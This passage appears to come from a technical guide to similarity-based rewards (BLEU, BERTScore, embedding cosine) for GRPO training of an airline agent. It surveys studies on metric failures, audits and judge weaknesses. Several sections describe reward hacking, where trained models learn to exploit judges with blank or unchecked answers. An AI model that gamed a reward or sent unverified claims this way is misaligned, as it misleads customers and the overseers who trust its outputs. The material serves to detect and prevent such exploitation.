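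A single vector has to represent the whole message. BERTScore keeps one vector for each token, a word or piece of a word. Each vector also depends on the surrounding text, so "book" gets different vectors in "book a flight" and "read a book". The program pairs every token of the output with its most similar token in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. It does the same from the reference's side to get recall:

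$$P = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i} \max_j \cos(\hat{x}_i, x_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j} \max_i \cos(\hat{x}_i, x_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the vector of the output's $i$-th token, $x_j$ is the vector of the reference's $j$-th token, and $c$ and $r$ now count tokens. Several tokens in one text may match the same token in the other.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues illustrate BERTScore's advantage over BLEU with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares two adjacent words with the reference. BERTScore can pair "consumers" with "people" and "imported" with "foreign". It would also give some credit to "Done, you now fly on the 10th", since "fly" can pair with "flight" and "10th" with "10".

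The formula still penalizes an added "not" only slightly, because the average gives "not" no more weight than "to". Suppose identical words had a similarity of 1, and "not" had a similarity of 0 to every word in the reference. Recall would then be 1, precision 8/9 and the final score 0.94, the same as under token F1. In practice, "not" also changes the vectors of the words around it, which lowers the score somewhat.

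An optional setting gives rare tokens more weight. A token's weight is $-\ln$ of the share of references that contain it. If "your" occurs in nine out of ten of the airline's references, its weight is 0.1, while a date that occurs in one out of a hundred gets 4.6. This should make a wrong date lower the score more, but only to the extent that the encoder gives "10" and "11" different vectors.

### Why a false sentence can score higher than a paraphrase

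Developers usually train sentence encoders on pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its translation. Training moves the vectors of each pair closer together and pushes them away from the vectors of other texts in the same batch, so paraphrases end up close together even when they share few words. But most of the other texts are about something else, and topic alone is usually enough to tell them apart. Training therefore does little to separate a sentence from its negation, which is on the same topic.

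Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used nine encoders to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Similarity to the paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, while similarity to the negation ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. Eight encoders gave the negation the higher score, and the ninth gave both sentences 0.95.

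This pair was harder than most. Cao also tested the encoders on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Among the pairs with the highest ratings, the encoders placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation 77% of the time on average. Among pairs rated as roughly equivalent, with some important information different or missing, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time.

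Changed numbers can be even harder to detect. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a program that used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing, accepting any rewrite that scored at least 0.60. Frias tried 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and the program accepted all of them, with scores between 0.83 and almost 1. One replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The score was worst at ranking rewrites that changed a quantity or weakened "must" to "should". It ranked negations somewhat better, but still slightly worse than chance.

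A stricter threshold would not have solved this, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, in the same range as the false ones. According to Frias, the scores overlap because reversing an instruction often takes only one changed word, while restating it faithfully can change nearly every word, and cosine similarity follows wording more closely than meaning.

The vectors do contain some information about negation. When Frias compared paraphrases and reversals that kept the same share of the original words, the two best encoders ranked the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The encoder in the audited program did about as well as chance. Each task had only ten pairs of each kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

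In a GRPO group, however, the share of words in common with the reference can vary between rollouts. One rollout may copy the reference except for the date, while another rephrases all of it. When Frias put one of the two best encoders into the audited program, accuracy on newly written instructions was 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Embeddings can also make similar names hard to tell from identical ones. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) found this when it combined 50 people called some form of John, each with a different surname, with ten kinds of fact. Embedding only the name and the kind of fact worked better than embedding a whole sentence, presumably because the name then made up more of the text. An airline can't assume that the embedding of a full message will distinguish one John from another.

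Swapped roles are another danger. "The fee exceeds your refund" has the same words and topic as "Your refund exceeds the fee" but means the opposite. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists such swaps, along with negations and adjectives attached to the wrong noun, as near misses that a similarity threshold has to reject. These near misses are tolerable in a search engine, which only has to find texts on the right topic, but not in a reward for the flight agent.

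### Choosing an encoder and splitting long messages

The choice of encoder matters a great deal, and general rankings are a poor guide to it. Cao notes that popular benchmarks consist mostly of search, classification and clustering tasks, in which topic matters more than negation. A developer can learn more by testing encoders on a few dozen of the airline's own messages, each paired with a true paraphrase and with copies that have the date or name changed, or a "not" added or removed. The paraphrases should be worded very differently from the originals, because a poor encoder would score those too low.

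Small errors are harder to detect from embedding similarity when the text is longer. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about grants under a university affiliations program. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so reversing the meaning lowered the score less than adding two words of emphasis.

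Developers can limit this by splitting the output and the reference into sentences. The program compares each reference sentence with the most similar output sentence and averages the similarity scores. It should also compare each output sentence with the most similar reference sentence, because otherwise the agent could add a false sentence without lowering its score.

Averaging the sentence scores still hides isolated errors. If nine sentences score 1 and the tenth scores 0.5, the average is 0.95. Taking the lowest score gives 0.5, but then a single unusual phrasing can give a good message a low score. Splitting the answer into sentences can't help with "Your flight has not been moved to 10 December", which is already one short sentence.

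### Clipping, thresholds and rescaling

A cosine can be negative, so developers often clip it, replacing any value below 0 with 0. Clipping seldom changes the score, because ordinary sentences rarely have a negative cosine. In Cao's data, most encoders gave even unrelated sentences scores between 0.2 and 0.8, and the E5 family gave them scores between 0.6 and 1. A score of 0.8 can therefore mean close agreement under one encoder and almost none under another.

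Zhang, Kishore and colleagues rescale BERTScore to make it easier to read. They compute the average score $b$ of a million random sentence pairs and replace each score $s$ with $(s-b)/(1-b)$, so unrelated sentences score about 0. If BERTScore is the only reward, rescaling has practically no effect on GRPO, because GRPO standardizes the scores in each group.

A threshold does have an effect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a model to translate Tibetan into Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. Their reward is 0 up to a threshold $\tau$ and then rises in a straight line to 1:

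$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau} & s > \tau \end{cases}$$

They set $\tau$ at the level the model had reached after a short round of supervised training, so that reinforcement learning would refine decent outputs instead of amplifying differences between poor ones. The average similarity for translations was then 0.56. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.56 and four outputs have similarities of 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80:

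| Similarity | Advantage without threshold | Reward with threshold | Advantage with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −1.18 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 0.50 | −0.51 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| 0.80 | 1.52 | 0.55 | 1.71 |

With the threshold, training no longer distinguishes between the two worst outputs, and the third goes from slightly encouraged to discouraged. More of the update goes towards the best output. If all four outputs score above the threshold, the advantages don't change. If all four score below it, the group provides no training signal, so a threshold set too high brings back the main problem of a binary reward.

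When the reward has other parts, rescaling also changes how much similarity counts relative to them. Dividing by $1-\tau = 0.44$ makes each difference in similarity above the threshold count 2.27 times as much. A developer who changes $\tau$ should therefore also check the weights.

Changing the threshold $\tau$ cannot correct a wrong ranking. One of Cao's encoders, bge-base, gave the polar bear paraphrase a similarity of 0.88 and the negation 0.96. With $\tau = 0.8$, the paraphrase earns a reward of 0.40 and the negation 0.80. Raising $\tau$ to 0.9 reduces these rewards to 0 and 0.60.

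The best threshold also depends on how closely a message follows the reference's wording. Frias found a gap of 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the encoder and task, between the best thresholds for texts that shared many words and texts that shared few. A single threshold will be too lenient for near-copies or too strict for free paraphrases.

### Models trained on word overlap

In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about audiobook recordings, using overlap scores as the only reward. One of the rewards was METEOR, which also matches synonyms and different forms of a word. The table shows how training on each reward changed the scores on new questions.

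| Reward | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 51.3 | 53.0 | 91.2 |
| BLEU | 44.9 | 64.9 | 68.5 | 94.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 38.0 | 65.4 | 59.3 | 93.6 |
| METEOR | 37.7 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 94.0 |

Each reward did best on its own measure. BLEU was the safest choice, since training on it gave a ROUGE-L score only half a point lower than training on ROUGE-L directly, while training on ROUGE-L gave a BLEU score seven points lower than training on BLEU. Training on BLEU also gave a higher BLEU score than supervised fine-tuning, which reached 40.9. But every measure in the experiment compares the output with the same kind of reference text, so the results don't show whether the answers became more correct.

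Chang and colleagues used a more independent test. They trained models to follow general instructions, many of them writing tasks, with BLEU as the only reward. GPT-4.1-mini then graded the results on four benchmarks without using BLEU. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward model, which scores answers by how well people are likely to rate them, and with supervised fine-tuning for the same number of steps.

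| Model | Before training | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

BLEU performed nearly as well as the reward model on the two larger models and took about an eighth of the time or less to compute. It had no clear advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same references and needs no reward. Random rewards hardly improved the 7B model and made the 3B model worse, so BLEU's gains came from the content of the references.

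The choice of training prompts made a large difference. Chang and colleagues selected the prompts on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. Training on 1,000 of these brought the 7B model to 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts. Training on the 1,000 prompts with the highest BLEU scores left it at 33.4, slightly below its score before training.

The choice of references mattered about as much. Using the dataset's own references, about half of them written by people, gave 45.3, while using answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 34.6. Length may explain part of the gap, because Gemini's answers averaged about 670 tokens and the model in training could write at most 512. BLEU's brevity penalty would cut the score of a 512-token answer by about a quarter against a 670-token reference, even if every run of words matched.

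Using embeddings made no difference in this experiment. With the same five references per prompt, the 7B model averaged 44.2 whether the reward was BLEU or BERTScore.

These results are surprisingly good for a score that ranks the flight messages so badly, probably because the answers were much longer. A long answer that covers the right points in the right format shares many runs of words with a good reference, and the judge rewards it for the same qualities. In a confirmation message, one word can decide whether the whole answer is true. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on BLEU made more well-supported claims than the one trained with the reward model on two of three question sets, but it still got individual facts wrong. When asked about the oldest living person, it gave the wrong birthday for Kane Tanaka and wrote that she was still alive in October 2023, although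 she had died in 2022.

### Models trained on embeddings

Zhang, Liu and colleagues combined their thresholded cosine with a check that the output stayed in one language. Training raised the similarity of the Chinese translations to the references from 0.56 to 0.72, compared with only 0.64 when BLEU replaced the cosine. This comparison favours the cosine because similarity was used both as the reward and to evaluate the translations.

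Results were more mixed when a judge model compared the model trained on similarity with one that had received supervised fine-tuning on all the same data. For translation, the judge chose the supervised model's output in 59% of cases and the similarity-trained model's in 34%. For headlines, it chose the similarity-trained model's output in 51% of cases and the supervised model's in 35%. Headlines can be worded more freely than translations, so a reward that accepts different wordings is more useful for them. Translation training also damaged the model's general Chinese reading ability less with the similarity reward than with supervised fine-tuning.

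Similarity can serve as a reward even when there is no correct answer. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a model to write social media posts by comparing each new post with past ones. The program multiplies the new post's similarity to each past post by a weight for that past post's success, and the highest product is the reward. This calculation doesn't test whether the new post is true. An airline would have the same problem if it rewarded messages for resembling ones its customers had liked.

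In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with BERTScore and three other rewards. The model watches a film clip, describes it, reasons about it and then speaks the next line as one of the characters. BERTScore compares that line with a reference line, taken from the film or written by another model. The encoder is a version of DeBERTa that its developers had also trained to recognize contradictions. This might help with negation, but the study didn't test it. The other rewards cover the output's format, how well the description matches the video, and how much the description and reasoning raise the probability of the reference line.

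The program standardizes each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. Four lines whose BERTScores differ by a hundredth therefore influence training as much as four lines with very different scores. When all the lines are about equally close to the reference, much of the training signal from BERTScore could be noise.

A judge model rated the results for visual accuracy, fit with the character and natural speech. The average was 69.8 after supervised training and 73.1 after reinforcement learning. Two changes to the reward suggest that BERTScore contributed little to this gain:

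| Training | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.8 |
| All four rewards | 73.1 |
| Without the reward for useful description and reasoning | 69.9 |
| All four rewards, with more weight on BERTScore | 70.3 |

Without the reward for useful description and reasoning, BERTScore and the other two rewards together added only 0.1 points to the supervised model's rating. Ratings dropped in the last row, where BERTScore had a weight of 1.2 and the others 1.0. Setting all four weights to 1.0 had left the ratings almost unchanged, so the drop came from the extra weight on BERTScore. Wang and colleagues think this weight pushed the model towards imitating the surface of the reference line. They report one training run for their main results, so part of the drop could be chance. They also didn't test directly whether the model needed BERTScore by removing it altogether.

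## Testing whether a similarity score tracks correctness

BLEU ranked the flight messages badly but worked well as a reward in Chang and colleagues' experiment, so a metric's results elsewhere are a poor guide to how it will work for a particular agent. A few hundred of the agent's outputs, labelled for correctness, are usually enough to test the metric before training. The test is whether correct messages score higher than wrong ones for the same prompt, and whether changing one number, name or negation in a correct message lowers its score.

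### Ranking answers to the same prompt

The developer picks about 100 prompts like those in the training data and samples eight rollouts for each from the untrained agent. Someone with access to the booking records labels each message correct or wrong without seeing its score. For every prompt that has both kinds of message, a program then compares each correct message with each wrong one. If $C$ is the set of correct messages, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $s$ the similarity score, the win rate for the prompt is

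$$w = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{v \in W} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_c > s_v] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_c = s_v] \right)$$

The win rate is the share of pairs in which the correct message scores higher, with ties counting as half. The audit's main result is the win rate averaged over prompts, and random scores would average 0.5. For the four flight messages in the previous section, ROUGE-L scored the false ones 0.94 and 0.88 and the true ones 0.63 and 0, so its win rate is 0. Token F1 ranks one of the four pairs correctly, so its win rate is 0.25.

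Averaging within prompts matters because some prompts produce higher scores than others regardless of correctness. Most short confirmations score high because they have few natural wordings, while most explanations of the fare rules score low because they have many. Suppose the agent gets seven of eight confirmations right but only one of eight explanations, and in both groups every wrong message scores higher than every correct one. The win rate within each prompt is 0. But if the developer pools all 16 messages, the seven correct confirmations outscore the seven wrong explanations, so 49 of the 64 pairs come out right, or 77%. GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt, so this score would train the agent towards wrong messages despite the high pooled win rate.

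The win rate doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. To account for the size of the gaps, the developer can compute the GRPO advantages for each group and average them over the correct messages. In the flight example, ROUGE-L gave the true messages advantages of 0.05 and −1.65, an average of −0.80. A negative average means the update pushes the agent away from correct messages.

Eight rollouts for one prompt provide less evidence than one rollout for each of eight prompts, because a checker often makes the same mistake on all rollouts for a prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based checkers in which errors within a group of eight had a correlation of 0.53. So the uncertainty depends mostly on the number of prompts. With 100 prompts that have both correct and wrong messages, the standard error of the average win rate is at most about 0.05, which is enough to distinguish a good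 score from a useless one but not a win rate of 0.70 from one of 0.75.

The labels also cover only messages the agent wrote before training. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge given no reference answer correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. Labelling another batch partway through training would show whether the score still ranks the agent's newer messages correctly.

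### Changing one detail at a time

Some harmful mistakes are too rare to show up in 800 rollouts, so the audit should also include the hand-written tests suggested earlier for choosing an encoder, which pair each reference with a false copy and a true paraphrase:

| Detail | Reference | False copy | True paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | You now fly on 10 December | You now fly on 11 December | Your new departure date is the 10th |
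| Name | We have moved Ana Ruiz's flight | We have moved Eva Ruiz's flight | Ana Ruiz is now on a later plane |
| Negation | You don't need to pay a fee | You need to pay a fee | The change is free |

The similarity score passes the test if the paraphrase scores higher than the false copy. Checking only that the reference itself scores higher than the false copy would be too easy, because almost any metric gives identical texts the top score.

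Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, used a similar method to test four programs that check mathematical answers. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 correct answers. Some kinds keep the meaning and others change it, so the kind of rewriting determines whether the new answer is correct, and nobody had to label the results. The four programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that kept the meaning. Many of the rejections had trivial causes. For one program in its default configuration, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and even a full stop after a correct answer could cause a rejection.

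Xin also found that one program accepted 16% of answers that were off by one. Because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%, it accepted all of these answers when the correct answer was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. An average would have hidden this error, so a developer should report the results separately for dates, prices, names and negations, and for small and large numbers.

Crashes should also have their own column, separate from verdicts. The program with the off-by-one error returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, but every verdict it returned on them was correct. If a checker crashed on every false message of some kind, counting the crashes as rejections would give it a perfect record on those messages. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty checkers, similarly reports an error rate as "N/A" when there are no cases to calculate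 it from.

### How GRPO enlarges tiny differences

Suppose four rollouts all give the right date in slightly different words and score 0.62, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59. Their mean is 0.605 and their standard deviation is 0.0112, so GRPO gives them advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Four messages that range from excellent to useless and score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 would get the same advantages. Training would therefore favour one wording of the right date over another as strongly as it would favour an excellent message over a useless one.

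A binary reward doesn't have this problem, because four correct messages would all get 1 and produce no update. With a similarity score, groups that are entirely correct or entirely wrong still change the model, even though they don't contribute to the audit's win rate. If the agent is already right most of the time, much of its training could teach it to copy the reference's style.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation mostly amplifies noise when the rollouts in a group are about equally good. Leaving out the division improved results in experiments with dense, noisy rewards but made little difference on mathematics with binary rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error of GRPO's update for a prompt has a lower limit inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. All else being equal,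 halving the standard deviation quadruples that limit.

The table compares several ways of handling the four similar scores:

| Method | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Dr. GRPO, no division | 0.015 | 0.005 | −0.005 | −0.015 |
| TreeRPO, division by $\mu(1-\mu)$ | 0.063 | 0.021 | −0.021 | −0.063 |
| GRPO after rounding to one decimal place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
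| GRPO with $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.25 |

*TreeRPO* (2025) proposes dividing each reward's difference from the group mean $\mu$ by $\mu(1-\mu)$, to avoid enlarging small differences in continuous rewards. This also changes the advantages for binary rewards, because $\mu(1-\mu)$ is their variance rather than their standard deviation. A group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would get advantages of 4 and −1.33, whereas dividing by the standard deviation would give 1.73 and −0.58.

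Rounding removes the differences here, but it can also widen a small difference, turning 0.66 and 0.64 into 0.7 and 0.6. Raising $\epsilon$, the constant in GRPO's denominator, avoids these jumps. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the widely spaced scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 still get advantages of up to 1.17. The audit can help set $\epsilon$. Correct messages for the same prompt should score alike, so the typical standard deviation of their scores is a rough estimate of the noise.

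DAPO, another variant of GRPO, skips groups in which every reward is equal, as Gupta and Joshi note. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) therefore treats it as a third way of handling the standard deviation. But continuous similarity scores are almost never exactly equal, so this safeguard would not remove the group of four similar messages.

Giving similarity a small weight doesn't help either if the other rewards are tied. Suppose similarity has a weight of 0.1 and all four rollouts get 0 for making the wrong tool call. The total rewards are 0.062, 0.061, 0.060 and 0.059, and the advantages are the same as before. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found an extreme case of this with a small extra reward for each step an agent took. Its program standardized the rewards of up to 200 steps together, and advantages reached magnitudes between 5 and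 9. The largest possible advantage in a pool of $n$ rewards is $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 1.73 for four rollouts and 14.1 for 200 steps.

### Word overlap compared with embeddings

Published tests can suggest which scores to include in the audit. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) compares nine similarity measures for a reward that doesn't need a reference answer. A small language model guesses the instruction from a response, and the reward is the similarity between the guess and the real instruction. The paper tests this reward on RewardBench2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses to each prompt, so a random choice is right 25% of the time. Like GRPO, this test compares only responses to the same prompt.

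| Similarity measure | Best response chosen |
|---|---|
| Token F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, asked for a similarity score | 31.8% |
| Cosine of RoBERTa embeddings | 27.7% |

The figures are averages over four Qwen3 models that guessed the instructions. Token F1's lead over BERTScore is small, and BERTScore was slightly ahead with one of the models. Token F1's lead of almost ten points over the RoBERTa cosine is more convincing, because repeated runs of the method typically varied by about two points.

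Wang, Brahman and colleagues suggest that token F1 did well because instructions are short and often depend on exact words. The names "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings, for instance, but an instruction about one city is no use for the other. An airline's messages could depend on exact words in the same way. However, the experiment compared guessed instructions with the originals, and a good answer can differ from its reference in wording much more than a guessed instruction differs from the original.

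The method was also much better at catching irrelevant answers than false ones. Across 13 small models, it chose the best response 59.6% of the time on tests of staying on topic, but only 27.9% of the time on tests of factual accuracy, which is barely better than chance.

### What happened after training on BERTScore alone

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, compared BERTScore with a judge as a training signal. Their model was trained to reconstruct a short text from the vector that a language model computed while processing it. The model produced eight attempts for each training text. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make one output more likely relative to another.

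One version chose the pairs by BERTScore. In the others, Qwen3-32B used only the reconstruction to answer a question about either the gist of the text or a detail in it, then graded its answer against the original. The table shows the results on 1,560 new texts, with a separate F1 score for the names and numbers in each reconstruction.

| Training signal | BERTScore | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers |
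|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 | not reported |
| Judge, gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| Judge, detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 |

Training on the judge's grades raised both content scores and lowered BERTScore. Training on BERTScore seems to have had almost no effect, perhaps because the best and worst attempts differed in ways the model couldn't learn from. Both content scores fell slightly, but the fall of 0.007 in the gist score is too small to show that training on BERTScore did harm. BERTScore itself didn't rise, so the model wasn't hacking the reward.

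The judge's advantage is harder to measure because Qwen3-32B provided both the training signal and the final grades. In an additional test, GPT-4.1-mini judged a model trained for four rounds on a mix of gist, detail, and names and numbers. The model's score for identifying what harmful requests were asking for rose from 0.64 to 0.77, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from fitting one judge's grading.

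But training also made some facts less accurate. On one-sentence medical summaries, the share of reconstructions that gave the patient's age to within two years fell from 49% to 27%, and the share that gave the right sex fell from 96% to 70%. Both judge-based signals in the table also made names and numbers less accurate. A judge that mainly rewards the gist could similarly improve an airline's messages overall while making their dates less reliable.

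### A more accurate checker can still be a worse reward

A small 2026 experiment on grade-school mathematics found that the most accurate extractor for reading a model's answers was not the best one to use for rewards. An extractor is a rule for finding the answer in a solution, and the researcher compared three: take the last number, accept the correct number anywhere in the text, or take the number between two answer tags. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the real final answer in 500 solutions, and the researcher used these labels to calculate an F1 score for each extractor's verdicts. The researcher had first labelled 50 solutions to check Claude's labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 48 solutions, and the other two disagreements turned out to be the researcher's mistakes.

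Next, the researcher used each extractor as the reward for training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. Claude judged the answers that the trained models generated with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The last column shows results for answers generated by sampling tokens at random, as in training, and scored by their last number.

| Reward | F1 as a checker | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, sampled |
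|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Last number | 0.938 | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Correct number anywhere | 0.813 | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Number between tags | 0.473 | 0.480 | 0.282 |

The most faithful extractor was the worst reward under greedy decoding. But each reward had only one run, with 100 training problems and 50 test problems, so the accuracies of 0.320, 0.460 and 0.480 are 16, 23 and 24 correct answers. A difference of seven or eight answers between single runs could be chance. With sampling, the last-number reward came second and beat the untrained model. The experiment is at most a counterexample to the idea that a more accurate checker always makes a better reward.

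A reward for using the answer tags had a much clearer effect. The share of solutions with the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025, mostly within the first 20 training steps. An audit should catch a reward like this. Wrong solutions can use the tags as well as correct ones, so the win rate would probably be close to 0.5.

The extractors are a harder case, because an audit would have favoured the one that did worst. Huang and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge made a worse training reward. After a good audit result, the developer should therefore do a short training run, with a person or a different checker grading the outputs, before paying for a full one.

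### Judge models and empty answers

If similarity fails the audit, the usual alternative is a judge model, which can correctly mark "Done, you now fly on the 10th" as equivalent to the reference. But judges sometimes wrongly accept an answer that gives no information, which token F1 never does.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a model's responses collapsed into short phrases such as "Solution" during training. They then gave a range of judges ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:". Each judge also saw the correct answer. The table shows how often the judges accepted these responses on questions from many subjects.

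| Judge | Average of ten responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 4.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Master-RM-7B, trained to resist such responses | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A judge that does well on one kind of question may not do well on another. General-Verifier accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 66.8% of problems in a mathematics test, and GPT-o1 accepted "Thought process:" for 10.8% of general reasoning questions. Larger judges were often more vulnerable to such answers than medium-sized ones. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped, but taking a majority vote of several verdicts did not reliably help.

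These judges are now old. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested newer ones on 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant response. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, accepted essentially one kind, while xVerify-0.5B, a much smaller verifier from 2025, accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems. This weakness depends on the judge, so the audit should include a handful of empty and irrelevant messages for any judge or similarity score. That includes embedding scores, because even unrelated texts can have a cosine similarity well above zero.

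A flaw matters for training only if the agent sometimes produces the output that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues estimate this risk before training by multiplying how often the model produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it, a product they call exposure. Suppose the flight agent sends a blank message in 0.5% of rollouts and the judge accepts 90% of those, while it sends "Your request is complete" without checking anything in 4% and the judge accepts 30%. With 256 rollouts per training step, the judge rewards the blank message about 1.2 times per step and the unchecked claim about 3.1 times, so the unchecked claim is the bigger danger even though the judge catches it more reliably.

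In 36 GRPO runs with seven judges, Lyu and colleagues found that the model learned to exploit the judge in 12. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. The judge's general accuracy did not help predict exploitation. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

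The researchers had to plant the patterns in the models by fine-tuning, because they otherwise appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses. None of the control runs without planted patterns led to exploitation within 300 steps. Neither did any run on easy problems, presumably because an accepted empty answer stands out less when many honest answers in the group also earn the reward. An audit should therefore include plenty of hard prompts.

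### How often judges and trained verifiers are wrong

Checkers that score full answers can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a general language model that, used as a judge, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Their formula from the first section gives a signal strength $J$ of 0.50 for the language model and 0.90 for the rules. But on general science questions, where answers vary more in wording, rules accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. A language-model judge is therefore worth considering for the agent's messages but not for its booking codes.

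Gupta and Joshi also report a rough threshold for judge accuracy from an experiment. Training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the model worse, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

Developers can also train a verifier, a model that only checks answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues built Master-RM-7B by adding 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to 160,000 ordinary examples. The new examples didn't make it worse at normal grading. On 500 answers, its agreement with human labels was 0.90 after correcting for chance. However, they tested the verifier on fixed answers and didn't report using it as the reward to train another model.

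More accurate verifiers have improved trained models less than you might expect from their accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify was far more accurate than a popular rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Using a small verifier only to recheck answers that the rules had rejected added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. Another combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

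A weak verifier can do worse than the rules it replaces, particularly if it accepts too many wrong answers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), models learning to program reached a peak score of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. The study concludes that a verifier isn't necessarily a useful reward just because it recognises most correct programs, although it didn't separately test how much harm came from accepting wrong ones.

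### Rubrics

A rubric splits the judge's task into a list of criteria for each prompt, such as "gives the new date" and "says whether there is a fee". The judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Rubrics are useful for long answers without a single correct version, but the judge can be wrong about any criterion and the list can leave something out.

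*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems on medical and science questions. It compared several judges with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The percentages are shares of all criteria the judges assessed.

| Judge | Medical, wrongly credited | Medical, wrongly rejected | Science, wrongly credited | Science, wrongly rejected |
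|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

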